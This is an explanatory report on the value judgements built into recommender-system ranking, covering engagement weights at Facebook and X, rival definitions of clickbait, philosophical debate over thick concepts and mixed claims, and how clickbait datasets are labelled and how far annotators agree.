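# Value judgements in defining clickbait and wellbeing for recommender systems

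## How a feed is ranked and where value judgements enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, articles or products, for a particular person. Social media feeds, video sites, news aggregators and online shops all use recommender systems. A screen has room for only a few of the available items, so designers need a standard for what goes first. Most large services rank items by recorded behaviour, such as what people click, watch, like and share. Critics object that people click on many things they would be better off without. Calling an item "clickbait" expresses this objection, and proposals to rank for satisfaction or wellbeing are attempts to address it. Both the objection and the proposals rest on judgements about what is good for people.

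People tell a search engine what they are looking for, but a recommender usually has no query to work from. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, consider this the most obvious difference between the two, and a useful one, because people cannot search for news they have not yet heard of. The lack of a query also leaves the operator to decide what the person would want to see.

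The first recommender systems relied on users to rate items. *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop held by the industry and civil-society body Partnership on AI, goes back to GroupLens, a 1990s filter for the discussion forum Usenet. Readers could rate each post with a single keystroke. Netflix began with star ratings. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to signals that required no effort from users. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's history of clicks.

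### From a mass of posts to an ordered list

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the modern procedure in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Scoring every post on a large platform for every user would take far too long, so the system first uses a fast, rough filter to select a few hundred candidates. The documentation that X, formerly Twitter, publishes with its code describes two pools of candidates, one from accounts the user follows and one from the rest of the platform.

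Next, a machine-learned model predicts whether the user would like, reply to, share or hide each candidate post. It works mainly from past behaviour, using how people with a similar record treated posts with a similar record. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years builds up a record covering more than half a million videos. The predictions are still weak for any one person and post (on most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended items), but they work well enough over millions of people.

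The system then combines the predictions into one number for each post. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Finally it sorts the candidates by score, with some adjustments, for instance a rule that keeps one prolific poster from filling the whole screen.

*Engagement* is recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and return visits. An *objective* is the quantity that people build or train a system to maximise, and in most feeds it is a weighted mixture of kinds of engagement. A company may care about revenue, or about whether users are still content a year from now, but neither goal helps it decide which of two posts to show someone now. Engagement is more practical because clicks and likes are available immediately and for every post.

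The model learns the probabilities from data. People choose which actions go into the sum, and people set the weights.

### What the weights look like

In 2018 Facebook began to rank its feed by a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". Internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen later leaked show that a reshare had 30 times the weight of a like. In 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Narayanan's reconstruction of the formula also includes a multiplier for how close the user was to the poster. If engagement were the only goal, this multiplier would be redundant, since a model that predicts engagement well will already learn whether someone prefers friends to brands. He interprets it as a deliberate choice to favour friends and family, even if this somewhat reduced short-term engagement, in the hope of a longer-term satisfaction that the system could not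 measure.

Twitter published part of its code in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, took the ranking weights from an accompanying file, which it assumed was accurate. A like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered for 75. X published more in August 2026. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that the new release included the parameters that weigh the signals, but that X kept back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. According to The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026), a like still has a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply has dropped to 5, and the highest weight, 20, now goes to copying a post's link. Predicted blocks, mutes and reports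 lower a post's score.

The Space Lab warns against reading these weights to mean that a copied link is worth 40 likes, because they multiply predictions about one viewer. A post doesn't gain 20 points each time someone copies its link. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that, according to the explanation in the code, the weights also compensate for how rare an action is. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.2% chance of copying its link. The like then contributes 0.05 to the score and the link 0.04. An engineer might choose the large weight just so that the rare action has a noticeable effect on the score, without believing that it is 40 times as good as a like.

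The trade-off still applies regardless of what the engineer believed. One extra percentage point in the predicted chance that a user copies the link raises a post's score as much as 40 extra points in the predicted chance of a like. Someone chose that rate, and a different one would change the order of the feed.

### Two headlines

An invented example shows how much a ranking can depend on a single weight. A news site has two possible headlines for one article. Headline A ("The one thing your dentist never mentions") withholds the article's point, while headline B ("Rinsing after brushing washes off the fluoride") states it. Of the people who see A, 12% click, and 20% of those who click finish the article. For B, 6% click, and 80% of those finish.

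On clicks A comes out ahead, 0.12 to 0.06. On finished reads B does, because 0.06 × 0.80 is 0.048, while 0.12 × 0.20 is only 0.024. Now let the score count both, with a weight of 1 on a click and a weight *w* on a finished read:

score of A = 0.12 + 0.024*w*

score of B = 0.06 + 0.048*w*

The two are equal when 0.06 = 0.024*w*, which gives *w* = 2.5.

| Weight on a finished read | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
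|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.060 | A |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.108 | A |
| 2.5 | 0.180 | 0.180 | tie |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.300 | B |

So the site ranks B first if it gives a finished read more than 2.5 times the weight of a click. Even if it could predict exactly how many people will click and how many will finish, it would still have to decide whether a finished read is worth two clicks or five.

These two actions may also not be the right ones to count. Everyone who reads headline B gets its point, including the 94% who never click, and some of them may learn something from it. The log doesn't record that benefit. Some of the people who abandoned A may also have found what they wanted in the first paragraph and left happy. A designer who chooses which actions enter the sum is therefore deciding which benefits can count.

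### Facts, values and two kinds of preference

"Twelve per cent of readers click headline A" is a *descriptive* claim. It reports how things are, and observation can confirm or refute it. "A finished read is worth more than 2.5 clicks" is a *normative* claim, one about what is better or what ought to happen. People can argue sensibly about it, and facts are relevant to the argument, such as the fact that 96 of every 1,000 people shown A click and then give up, compared with 12 for B. But such facts alone cannot determine the figure of 2.5. A *normative assumption* is a premise about what is good, rational or truly wanted that observation alone cannot establish.

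In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a study carried out on Twitter's platform, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) start from the gap between engagement and value. A user may reply to a post because it made them angry, or watch addictive videos out of temptation, so engagement is some evidence of value but not the same thing. They say the designer has to decide how much a ranking should rely on likes compared with clicks or shares, and they call this a normative question.

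An engineer could set the weight *w* from data by picking the value that best predicts whether readers will return next month, or whether they will say in a survey that the article was worth their time. Finding that value is an empirical question, but choosing return visits or survey answers as the thing to predict is a value judgement.

According to Narayanan, Facebook surveyed users in early 2021 about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models to predict the answers. The posts with the widest reach were more often the bad ones. A first model successfully pushed objectionable material down the feed, but people then opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version. Facebook had measured both effects, but it still had to judge how many visits to the app a better feed was worth.

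The click log records *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from what people choose, and the survey records *stated preferences*, which people report when asked. If someone clicks on headline A every morning but says she wishes the site would stop writing headlines like it, she has a revealed preference for A and a stated preference against it.

Such conflicts occur in real feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked for them. An alternative ranking by stated preference contained less angry, partisan and hostile material, though it may also have reinforced echo chambers. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the content of users' feeds with their self-reported personal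 values and found that the two did not match. These descriptive results show that what people do differs from what they say they want, but they do not settle which of the two a feed should follow.

### How a proxy fails

A click is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. In Partnership on AI's example, early news recommenders translated "valuable to the user" into "the user clicked on the headline". What people now call clickbait gets the click without being valuable to the user.

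A proxy can work tolerably until it becomes a target. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure changes its meaning once people adopt it as a target, and in a feed this can happen through selection or adaptation. Even if clicks and usefulness mostly go together, a system that selects for the highest click rates will pick both some very useful articles and the articles whose headlines most overstate their content. Articles with exaggerated headlines will therefore be overrepresented at the top of the list. Publishers also adapt. A newsroom that tests two headlines and sees one bring in twice the traffic will write later headlines to match. Once most headlines withhold something, a click is even weaker evidence that the reader wanted the article.

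YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012. After sensational and sexualised thumbnails spread across the site, the company switched to expected watch time, under which a viewer who clicks and leaves after a minute adds only a minute. This reduced the reward for clicks alone, but people can also spend a long time on an angry video and regret it afterwards. Facebook's 2018 formula had a similar problem. In 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and the heavy weight on reshares was a likely cause. The 2020 cut left the weight on comments high, which Narayanan suspects rewarded divisive posts, because provoking arguments reliably draws comments. He grants that outsiders can't be sure without more internal documents.

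The thumbnails did very well by the measure YouTube was using, though, because people clicked on them. To call the result a failure, somebody at the company had to have a view of what makes a recommendation good that went beyond the click rate.

Many engineers would rather not make such value judgements. Narayanan finds the principle that "the algorithm knows best" widespread among them. He imagines an engineer who is asked to favour work-related posts during office hours and wonders who he is to decide, since people may secretly want to goof off at work and the data will show it if they do. This attitude is modest, and it reflects a fair worry about a handful of employees steering what billions of people read. Narayanan thinks that no design is neutral, including a feed that merely shows the newest posts first, since it too favours accounts that already have a large following. Stray and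 colleagues make an engineering argument that a system needs something to optimise, so it may be impossible to build one that avoids the bad without also defining the good.

It is disputed whether a designer can choose an objective for a feed without taking a view on what is good for people. A designer might let users' behaviour, their survey answers, or controls that each person adjusts determine the objective, and claim in each case to have kept personal opinions out of it. Critics and defenders of such claims disagree about whether these methods avoid the value judgement or only make it less visible.

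## Competing definitions of clickbait

A company that wants less clickbait in its feed has to tell its engineers what to look for, but people disagree about what the word means. Some definitions refer only to the text of a headline, while others depend on what is good for the reader.

In November 2014 Ben Smith, the editor of the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed, published an explanation there of why the site avoided clickbait, though many people considered BuzzFeed the main offender. Smith took his definition from the comedian Jon Stewart, who had compared the internet to carnival barkers who advertise a three-legged man and then show you a man with a crutch. Smith defined clickbait as a headline that overpromises on a story that underdelivers, and said that BuzzFeed's stories delivered. He considered it a matter of taste when people used the word for entertaining content they disliked.

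Critics on Twitter pointed to BuzzFeed's own home page. James Hamblin of *The Atlantic*, quoted in *The American Conservative*, agreed that BuzzFeed satisfied the curiosity it created. But he thought it misleading to deny that the site relied on curiosity, as great journalism always had.

Digiday (2014), a trade publication, collected rival definitions from around the industry. Julia Turner of Slate sided with Smith. Anthony De Rosa of the news app Circa defined clickbait as low-quality, formulaic content that exists to drive up page views. Alex Mizrahi, who ran a Twitter account called HuffPoSpoilers, objected to headlines that left out facts, such as those that said "this state" instead of Colorado. The editors of The Awl thought that publishers used the word for whatever they didn't do themselves and readers used it for whatever they didn't like, making it an insult much like "hipster".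 Brandon Gorrell of Thought Catalog thought people disagreed because their values differed, and that a list that bores a 30-year-old New Yorker with an arts degree might be a revelation to millions of younger people.

### Five definitions

The simplest definition is based on wording. A headline is clickbait if it contains any form on a list, such as a number followed by a plural noun, a question, or a stock phrase like "you won't believe". A short program can apply this rule, but the same forms appear in headlines that few people mind. Smith gives "31 Genius Hacks For Your Elementary School Art Class" as an example of a direct headline, though it is a numbered list. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Spanish for "Saved You a Click"), likewise deny that a question is enough to make a headline clickbait. One of their examples asks readers whether they remember where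 they were when a cyclist won an Olympic medal, a question no article could answer.

Mordecki and colleagues instead define clickbait as a technique of writing headlines and teasers that deliberately leave something out to make readers curious and get them to click. This relies on what journalists call the *curiosity gap*. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in what they know. A headline can produce this feeling by telling readers just enough to raise a question and offering the answer if they click. According to Mordecki and colleagues, curiosity is strongest when people know something about a topic but not everything, and it can make them seek out useless information if the answer is quick and easy to get.

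In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) distinguish curiosity, the desire to close a gap in one's knowledge, from wanting information to make a decision. A click on a headline that withholds information may therefore show only that the reader wanted the gap closed. Loewenstein also notes that satisfying curiosity tends to be disappointing, so readers might feel let down even by an article that fully answers the question.

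Smith defines clickbait by deception, meaning that the article doesn't match what the headline leads readers to expect. A headline can be clickbait under the withholding definition but not under this one. For example, one headline in the Spanish study tells readers they can find out the day's price of Argentina's unofficial dollar. The headline leaves out the price, but it isn't deceptive because the article gives it as 145 pesos.

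Smith also quotes Nilay Patel of The Verge, who describes clickbait as "a promise of value that isn't met". The word "value" makes the definition harder to apply. If a link offers a topless picture of Paris Hilton and leads to one of her fully dressed in a convertible, anyone can check that the headline was false. But if readers find a story less rewarding than they expected, someone would have to judge how rewarding it is and how much the headline gave them reason to expect.

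A definition by the gap between clicks and satisfaction uses data about readers rather than the text. The designer picks a sign of satisfaction, such as finishing the article or a good rating in a survey, and two thresholds, *a* and *b*. An item is clickbait if

probability of a click when shown > *a*, and probability of satisfaction after a click < *b*

For the two invented dentist headlines, finishing the article can serve as the sign of satisfaction. If *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.30, headline A (12% click, and 20% of those finish) is clickbait and headline B (6% click, and 80% of those finish) is not. If *b* is 0.15 instead, neither is clickbait. The click log doesn't determine the thresholds or the sign of satisfaction. The formula also averages over readers, so a list that thrills a fifth of the people who open it and bores the rest can count as clickbait for everyone.

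Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems could learn human preferences, defines clickbait roughly as something a person is likely to click on but "wouldn't really ultimately want to see". This definition combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about preference. The words "really" and "ultimately" imply that the urge to click doesn't count as wanting to see the item, and perhaps that mild contentment a minute later doesn't either. Since people want different things, the same item can be clickbait for one reader and not for another.

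### The same cases under each definition

Five cases that all draw many clicks show how far the definitions differ. The first is a real headline from the Spanish study, and the others are invented.

- A coy headline on an excellent article: "Africa eradicates polio: How it achieved this historic milestone".
- An honest headline on a trivial article: "31 photos of cats asleep on radiators".
- A misleading headline on an important article: "Your tap water is poisoning you", above a sober piece on how to check an old house for lead pipes.
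- Celebrity gossip, under a headline that names the singer and the footballer, which the reader enjoys and never regrets.
- A furious but accurate post about a council that is closing a hospital. The reader is angry and glad that she saw it.

| Case | Wording | Withheld information | Deception | Clicks without satisfaction | What the reader ultimately wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | no | yes | no | no | no |
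| Cats | yes | no | no | no, if readers enjoy it | depends on the reader |
| Tap water | no | no | yes | depends when she answers | depends how much she minds the false headline |
| Gossip | no | no | no | no | no, if her own view counts |
| Hospital | no | no | no | depends on the question | no |

Most people don't click on most headlines, as Smith points out, and someone who scans "You won't believe what happened to this Ebola hospital" learns nothing from it. Any definition of clickbait based only on people who clicked will miss this harm. The harm is a reason to call the polio headline clickbait too, though that may seem harsh when everyone who clicks gets a good article. In the polio case the harm is small, since the headline does report that the disease is gone.

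The tap-water headline is clickbait by Smith's standard. A survey's result may depend on its timing, because the reader may feel cheated if asked straight away but grateful if asked after she has replaced a lead pipe. Armstrong's definition does not clearly settle the case, because the reader can want to have read the article and also want publishers to stop lying to her. An editor might refuse to run the headline solely on the moral judgement that it is wrong to mislead people whether or not they benefit, which is not a judgement about the reader's good.

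None of the definitions makes the gossip clickbait if the reader's own opinion of it counts. De Rosa might still object that it has little redeeming value, but he would then be applying a standard the reader doesn't share and would need to explain why it should override hers.

The reader of the hospital post will answer no if a survey asks whether it made her feel good, and yes if it asks whether she is glad she saw it. Some people would want to demote the post for a different reason, because angry posts harm public debate. These definitions don't cover that harm, since it falls on people other than the reader.

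### An argument that the classification is a value judgement

Armstrong's definition supports an argument that nobody can identify clickbait without judging what is good for people.

1. An item is clickbait for a person only if she is likely to click on it and would ultimately rather not see it.
2. Records of behaviour show how likely she is to click, but they don't by themselves show what she would ultimately want.
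3. So anyone who classifies the item as clickbait has to add a premise about what she would ultimately want.
4. Such a premise is, or rests on, a judgement about what is good for her.
5. So classifying an item as clickbait requires a judgement about people's good.

Armstrong defends premise 2 with a theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour. He illustrates the consequence by comparing programmers who label photographs of dogs, a fairly objective category, with programmers who label clickbait, who have to draw on their own assumptions about what people really want. He considers it largely valid for programmers to rely on these assumptions, as long as they realise they are doing so and look out for users who differ. His reason is that people make very similar assumptions about one another, and the person concerned often agrees with the result.

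Premise 4 is easier to doubt, because what a reader would want on reflection sounds like a fact about her psychology, which someone could predict correctly without caring whether it was good for her. The premise still seems to hold in a weaker form: the classifier needs a normative assumption about which of her wants has authority, though not a full account of what makes her life go well. A reader might want to keep reading gossip at eight in the evening, wish at midnight that she had stopped, and not mind at all a week later. These are all facts about her, but somebody has to decide which of them counts as what she "really ultimately" wants, and it isn't obvious that more observation would settle it.

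### Defining clickbait without the reader's good

The most serious objection is to premise 1. Nobody has to accept Armstrong's definition, because clickbait can also be defined by its wording or by the information it withholds, without reference to what readers want. Applying a wording definition, for example by searching for "you won't believe", doesn't require a judgement about what is good for anyone.

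The Spanish study shows that a more plausible definition can also avoid a value judgement. Since annotators can't see a writer's intentions, Mordecki and colleagues had them label a teaser as clickbait if it leaves out information that isn't obvious from context and so arouses curiosity. "A golfer tested positive for coronavirus during the PGA Tour tournament" is not clickbait, because in June 2020 the first such case was news in itself. A similar headline about an unnamed Real Madrid player that November is clickbait, because by then matches went ahead despite positive tests and the news was which player would miss one. Agreement among the three annotators was 0.825 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Earlier studies with yes-or-no labels had reported between 0.36 and 0.73.

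That figure probably makes the definition look slightly better than it is, since two of the three annotators co-wrote the paper, and all three first discussed a trial batch of 100 items. The annotators also had to judge what an average reader of each newspaper already knows and which fact is the real news. For a headline about a postponed basketball game, the answer depended on how much the reader cares about the NBA, and the authors settled it by convention. Such judgements of relevance may not be entirely free of values, but an annotator can make them without asking whether clicking leaves the reader better off. Mizrahi, by contrast, counts missing information as clickbait only when there is no reason for it to be missing, which requires judging which reasons are good.

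So the argument doesn't hold for every definition. Its defenders can reply that the value judgement returns when a company decides to demote the headlines it has found. A company can establish that a headline leaves out the main fact without deciding whether it should appear lower, or by how much. Dentist headline A draws twice as many clicks as B, so in a ranking by clicks a penalty on withheld information changes their order only if it cuts A's score by more than half. The same penalty would also push down the polio article, and somebody has to decide whether having fewer headlines that withhold information is worth that loss.

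This reply is correct, but it supports only the weaker claim that acting on a classification of clickbait requires a reason. People can still classify clickbait without judging what is good for anyone. Any ranking rule needs a reason, including one that demotes posts in capital letters, and the reason doesn't have to be the reader's good. A company might demote headlines that withhold information because they are unfair to publishers who write plain ones, or because a user has ticked a box asking it to. In the second case, the company judges that it should follow the user's instructions, but it doesn't have to judge whether they are wise.

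The reply has more force when a company keeps the old word for its new category. If it announces that it has cut clickbait by a third, most people will think the feed has become better for them, even if the engineers only counted missing facts. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova raises a similar problem in The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?* She imagines a scientist who claims only to be curious about the patterns a measure of happiness reveals. If he announces that happy workers are more productive, she argues, he must be prepared for employers to use the finding to screen for and fire miserable people. Adopting a neutral definition doesn't remove his responsibility for how others will foreseeably use the result.

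### Whether clickbait is a thick concept

Philosophers use Bernard Williams's 1985 term *thick* for concepts that both describe and evaluate. If you call someone selfish, you criticise her and also say that she put her own interests ahead of other people's. "Bad" is a *thin* term, because it criticises without describing much. Williams called thick concepts both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains that they typically indicate a reason to do something, and that whether they apply depends on the facts.

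The application to clickbait is this author's, not Williams's. In everyday use, the word seems to qualify because it both describes and evaluates. It describes something, since nobody would call a badly written tax notice clickbait if no one ever opened it. It also evaluates, since "it's clickbait, and there's nothing bad about it" sounds odd. However, Gorrell agreed with a Twitter user who had said that everything is clickbait because getting people to click is a publisher's job, and that use is close to neutral.

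Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. R. M. Hare thought that a neutral equivalent was always at least possible. John McDowell objected that if "lewd" were just a neutral description with disapproval attached, an outsider with no grasp of the sexual morality behind it could learn the description and correctly predict what insiders would call lewd. He thought that no outsider could do this, and many philosophers conclude that the two parts are inseparable.

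The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes a way to accept McDowell's point about outsiders and still separate evaluation from description. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that a thick term may contain a plain evaluation and only a partial description. To call a distribution just, for instance, is to say that it is good because of some of its features as a distribution, without specifying which. An outsider would still have to find out which features the insiders consider good.

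On this pattern, "clickbait" would mean something like "bad because of some feature of how it gets people to click". That fits the 2014 quarrel well, since Smith thought the bad feature was a broken promise, Mizrahi a needless omission, and De Rosa worthless content made for page views. They could all share one concept while disagreeing about what makes a headline bad. This meaning would also explain why neutral substitutes don't quite match the insult. Turner reports that editors call a topic "clicky" if it will interest readers, but plenty of clicky stories have honest headlines. The definition based on withheld information applies to the polio headline and misses most of what De Rosa complains about.

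### Mixed claims

Alexandrova's notion of a *mixed claim* applies to research findings rather than single words. Alexandrova (2018) calls an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation mixed if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential (concerning a person's own good), political or aesthetic value judgement. Her subject is the science of wellbeing, so the extension to clickbait is again this report's own.

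Whether the claim that clickbait makes users visit a site less often is mixed depends on how clickbait is defined. If "clickbait" means headlines that omit a fact, the claim is not mixed, because a researcher can count both the omissions and the visits. If it means items that people would ultimately rather not see, the claim is mixed, at least if deciding which of a person's wants should take priority counts as a prudential judgement.

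People most want to test whether clickbait leaves readers worse off. No study could refute that claim if the definition of clickbait already includes harm to the reader. The withholding definition leaves the question open, and a study might find that some coy headlines benefit readers. But "worse off" is a prudential variable, so the claim is still mixed whichever definition of clickbait the researcher picks.

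In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* Alexandrova argues that science should keep mixed claims and develop principles for using them properly. She says in 3:16 AM's *On the Science of Wellbeing* that concepts need some vagueness and normativity to matter to people, and she is wary of replacing everyday concepts with technical ones, as some people would like to do by giving "wellbeing" a precise definition with no normative content. A company that defines clickbait as missing information could run into this problem. It might remove nearly every headline that leaves out a fact and find that users complain about clickbait as much as before, because they were bothered by the quality of the articles.

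## How clickbait is labelled and detected

Facebook announced three rounds of measures against clickbait between 2014 and 2017, and it changed its detection method each time. The announcements are short and addressed mainly to publishers, but they show fairly well which decisions came from users and which from the company's staff.

### Facebook's measures, 2014 to 2017

El-Arini and Tang's *News Feed FYI* announced the 2014 measures and described click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that urges people to click without telling them much about what they will see. As evidence that users disliked this, it cited a survey in which, 80% of the time, people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article before clicking. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The wording matters because people who say they like informative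 headlines in general might choose differently between two real ones.

Facebook then began to use people's behaviour to detect clickbait. It demoted links if people tended to come straight back after clicking, or if many people clicked but few liked, commented on or shared the post. Facebook's staff chose which behaviour would count as evidence of what users had complained about. They thought a quick return suggested that someone hadn't found what they wanted. That is often plausible, but a reader who checks the price of the dollar and leaves after five seconds has probably found what she wanted.

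The same announcement favoured links in Facebook's standard format over links in photo captions, citing studies in which the standard format received twice as many clicks. So Facebook treated a high click rate as a warning sign in one half of the announcement and as support for its choice in the other. The standard format shows the beginning of the article, which makes it easier to decide whether to click. This gave El-Arini and Tang a reason to treat the two cases differently, but they couldn't have got it from the click counts.

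Peysakhovich and Hendrix write in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that by 2016 publishers were still relying on clickbait and users were still complaining. This time Facebook judged the headlines themselves, and counted a headline as clickbait if it met either of two criteria. The first was withholding information that readers needed to understand what the article was about, as in "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet". The second was exaggerating the article and so creating misleading expectations, as in "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", when apples are bad only for people who eat too many. Facebook categorised tens of thousands of headlines, and a team of employees reviewed thousands of them and checked one another's work. Peysakhovich and Hendrix don't say how often the reviewers disagreed.

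A program then identified phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines and absent from the others, much as a spam filter does. Facebook ranked links lower if they came from a website or Page that consistently posted clickbait, so an honest headline from that source would rank lower too. Users had complained about wasting their time, while the reviewers checked whether headlines withheld information or exaggerated, and the program detected phrases. An article could waste someone's time even if its headline neither withheld information nor exaggerated, and a headline could do either without using a stock phrase.

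In *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*, Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) announced that Facebook would now judge withholding and exaggeration separately. They gave an engineering reason, which was that the previous year's work had taught them they could detect each kind better on its own. Separate signals would also let a company penalise one kind more heavily than the other, which requires a view about which is worse. Facebook also began to demote individual posts, raised the number of categorised headlines to hundreds of thousands, and by December 2018 had extended the demotions to at least ten more languages. It did not state the size of the penalties in any of the three announcements.

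Poynter (2017), a journalism organisation, welcomed Facebook's 2017 demotion of headlines that withhold information as another step towards the end of clickbait. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (Munger et al., 2019) cites figures from the analytics firm BuzzSumo that partly support this. Before the change, the top headlines of this kind were each shared on Facebook millions of times, and afterwards only two passed 200,000 shares. The drop suggests that the demotion worked as intended, but not that readers were better off. BuzzSumo also reported a rise in partisan sharing, and found that headlines containing "will make you", which usually promise an emotion and need not leave out any facts, drew by far the most engagement in the spring of 2017.

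### The programmers' own sense of clickbait

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes a common three-phase pattern, with Facebook's 2014 and 2016 measures among its examples. Designers first notice a bad outcome and name a category for it, such as clickbait. They then develop a way to find instances, usually by training a model on labels from paid workers or on users' reports and survey answers. Finally, they adjust the system to make the category rarer, which they can do by adding the category to the training objective, preferring to launch changes that reduce it, or moving individual items down the list.

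According to Stray and colleagues, classifiers trained on human labels reduce clickbait better than hand-designed measures such as time spent away. They attribute this to more human feedback and a more flexible model. They object that designers fix the problems they happen to notice, which gives priority to the designers' own moral views. This objection applies less clearly to Facebook, because its staff cited complaints and a survey. But users didn't write the criteria, label the headlines or set the penalty.

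Armstrong looks for the programmers' judgement in the labelling phase. He imagines a company that selects some examples of clickbait and trains a neural network on how people engage with them. Programmers then sort the posts the network flags into clear examples and clear non-examples. They retrain the network on the results, audit it occasionally, and inspect its workings to remove errors. They therefore choose the starting examples, the labels, the number of rounds and the features worth keeping. For each choice, they have to rely on their own sense of what people really want, unlike programmers who label photographs of dogs.

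He warns that even work that feels like debugging can introduce such assumptions. Suppose a network flags obituaries as clickbait because many people open them and few press "like". A programmer who removes them from the flagged set may think she is correcting an obvious error, but the program has not malfunctioned. She has judged that people want to read obituaries, and she is very probably right.

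Facebook's written criteria reduce this dependence. A reviewer doesn't need to consider whether anyone will regret the click to see that a headline leaves out who fell on the red carpet. Exaggeration is harder to judge, because the reviewer needs a sense of how much the story matters. Armstrong also expects that rules based on programmers' assumptions will work badly on new kinds of material, and that programmers will have to patch them with more assumptions. Facebook's 2016 criteria don't settle whether the headline "this will make you cry" is clickbait when the story does make people cry.

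### How far annotators agree

It would matter less whose sense of clickbait went into a system if everyone had the same one. Researchers who build clickbait datasets give each item to several annotators and usually report their agreement as *kappa*. Simple percentages are misleading, because people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

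Suppose two annotators each call 20 of 100 headlines clickbait, and they give the same label to 84 of the 100. Their expected chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If each had called half of the headlines clickbait, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 84 matches would give a kappa of 0.68. Because kappa depends on how often annotators label headlines as clickbait, small differences in kappa between datasets may not reflect differences in how often annotators agreed. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators.

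Published datasets differ considerably. *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018) describes Webis 2017, a collection of English tweets. *What Makes You CLIC* (Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues, 2025) describes Croatian headlines labelled by volunteers, and TA1C, by Mordecki and colleagues, is a Spanish dataset. *YTClickbait21K* (Islam, Jubaer and colleagues, 2026) covers YouTube videos from channels in 29 countries, and *BanClickThumb* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers YouTube videos in Bengali.

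| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Instructions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webis 2017 | 38,517 tweets | five crowd workers per tweet | several definitions and a few examples | 0.21 on four grades, 0.36 on two |
| CLIC | 2,907 headlines | five volunteers per headline, from a pool of eight | yes or no, without seeing the article | 0.53 |
| YTClickbait21K | 21,238 videos | three per video | written guide with five criteria, and group meetings | about 0.65 |
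| TA1C | 3,500 tweets | three, two of them authors | clickbait only if it withholds information, with rules for borderline cases | 0.825 |
| BanClickThumb | 7,147 titles with thumbnails | at least three per item, from a pool of ten | clickbait if exaggerated, misleading or unfulfilled by the video | 0.83 to 0.93 |

Potthast and Hagen thought that every tweet with a link baits readers to some extent, and that whether the baiting goes too far is subjective. They therefore had crowd workers rate how heavily each tweet used clickbait techniques: "not", "slightly", "considerably" or "heavily". The workers' Fleiss' kappa of 0.21 somewhat overstates their disagreement, because the measure gives a disagreement between "slightly" and "considerably" the same weight as one between "not" and "heavily". Merging the four grades into two raised kappa to 0.36. Trained experts who had labelled an earlier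 collection reached only 0.35, so the crowd workers' lack of expertise was probably not the main problem.

The organisers of the challenge judged each detector mainly by how close its scores came to the workers' average rating of each tweet. A tweet that splits the workers between "not" and "heavily" can get much the same average as one that they all place near the middle, though a company might want to treat the two differently.

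The Croatian volunteers saw only headlines, as people do when they scroll through a feed. Anđelić and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to errors on headlines that are sensational but accurate. They interpret their moderate kappa as confirmation that clickbait is subjective. Mordecki and colleagues instead wrote detailed rules to remove as much of the subjectivity as they could. For instance, the rules exclude sensational headlines that leave nothing out, which people might well have disagreed about.

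### What high agreement proves

Annotators may agree because a rule is clear, even if it isn't useful. If they labelled every headline that contains a numeral, kappa would be close to 1, but the labels wouldn't show whether those headlines are bad for readers. The Spanish result is probably due in large part to clear rules. It shows that people can apply the withholding definition consistently, but not that withholding is what readers object to.

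Clear rules explain the Bengali result less convincingly, because annotators have to judge whether a title is exaggerated. They may have agreed because they shared a sense of what a fair title looks like. This would support Armstrong's view that people make very similar assumptions about one another.

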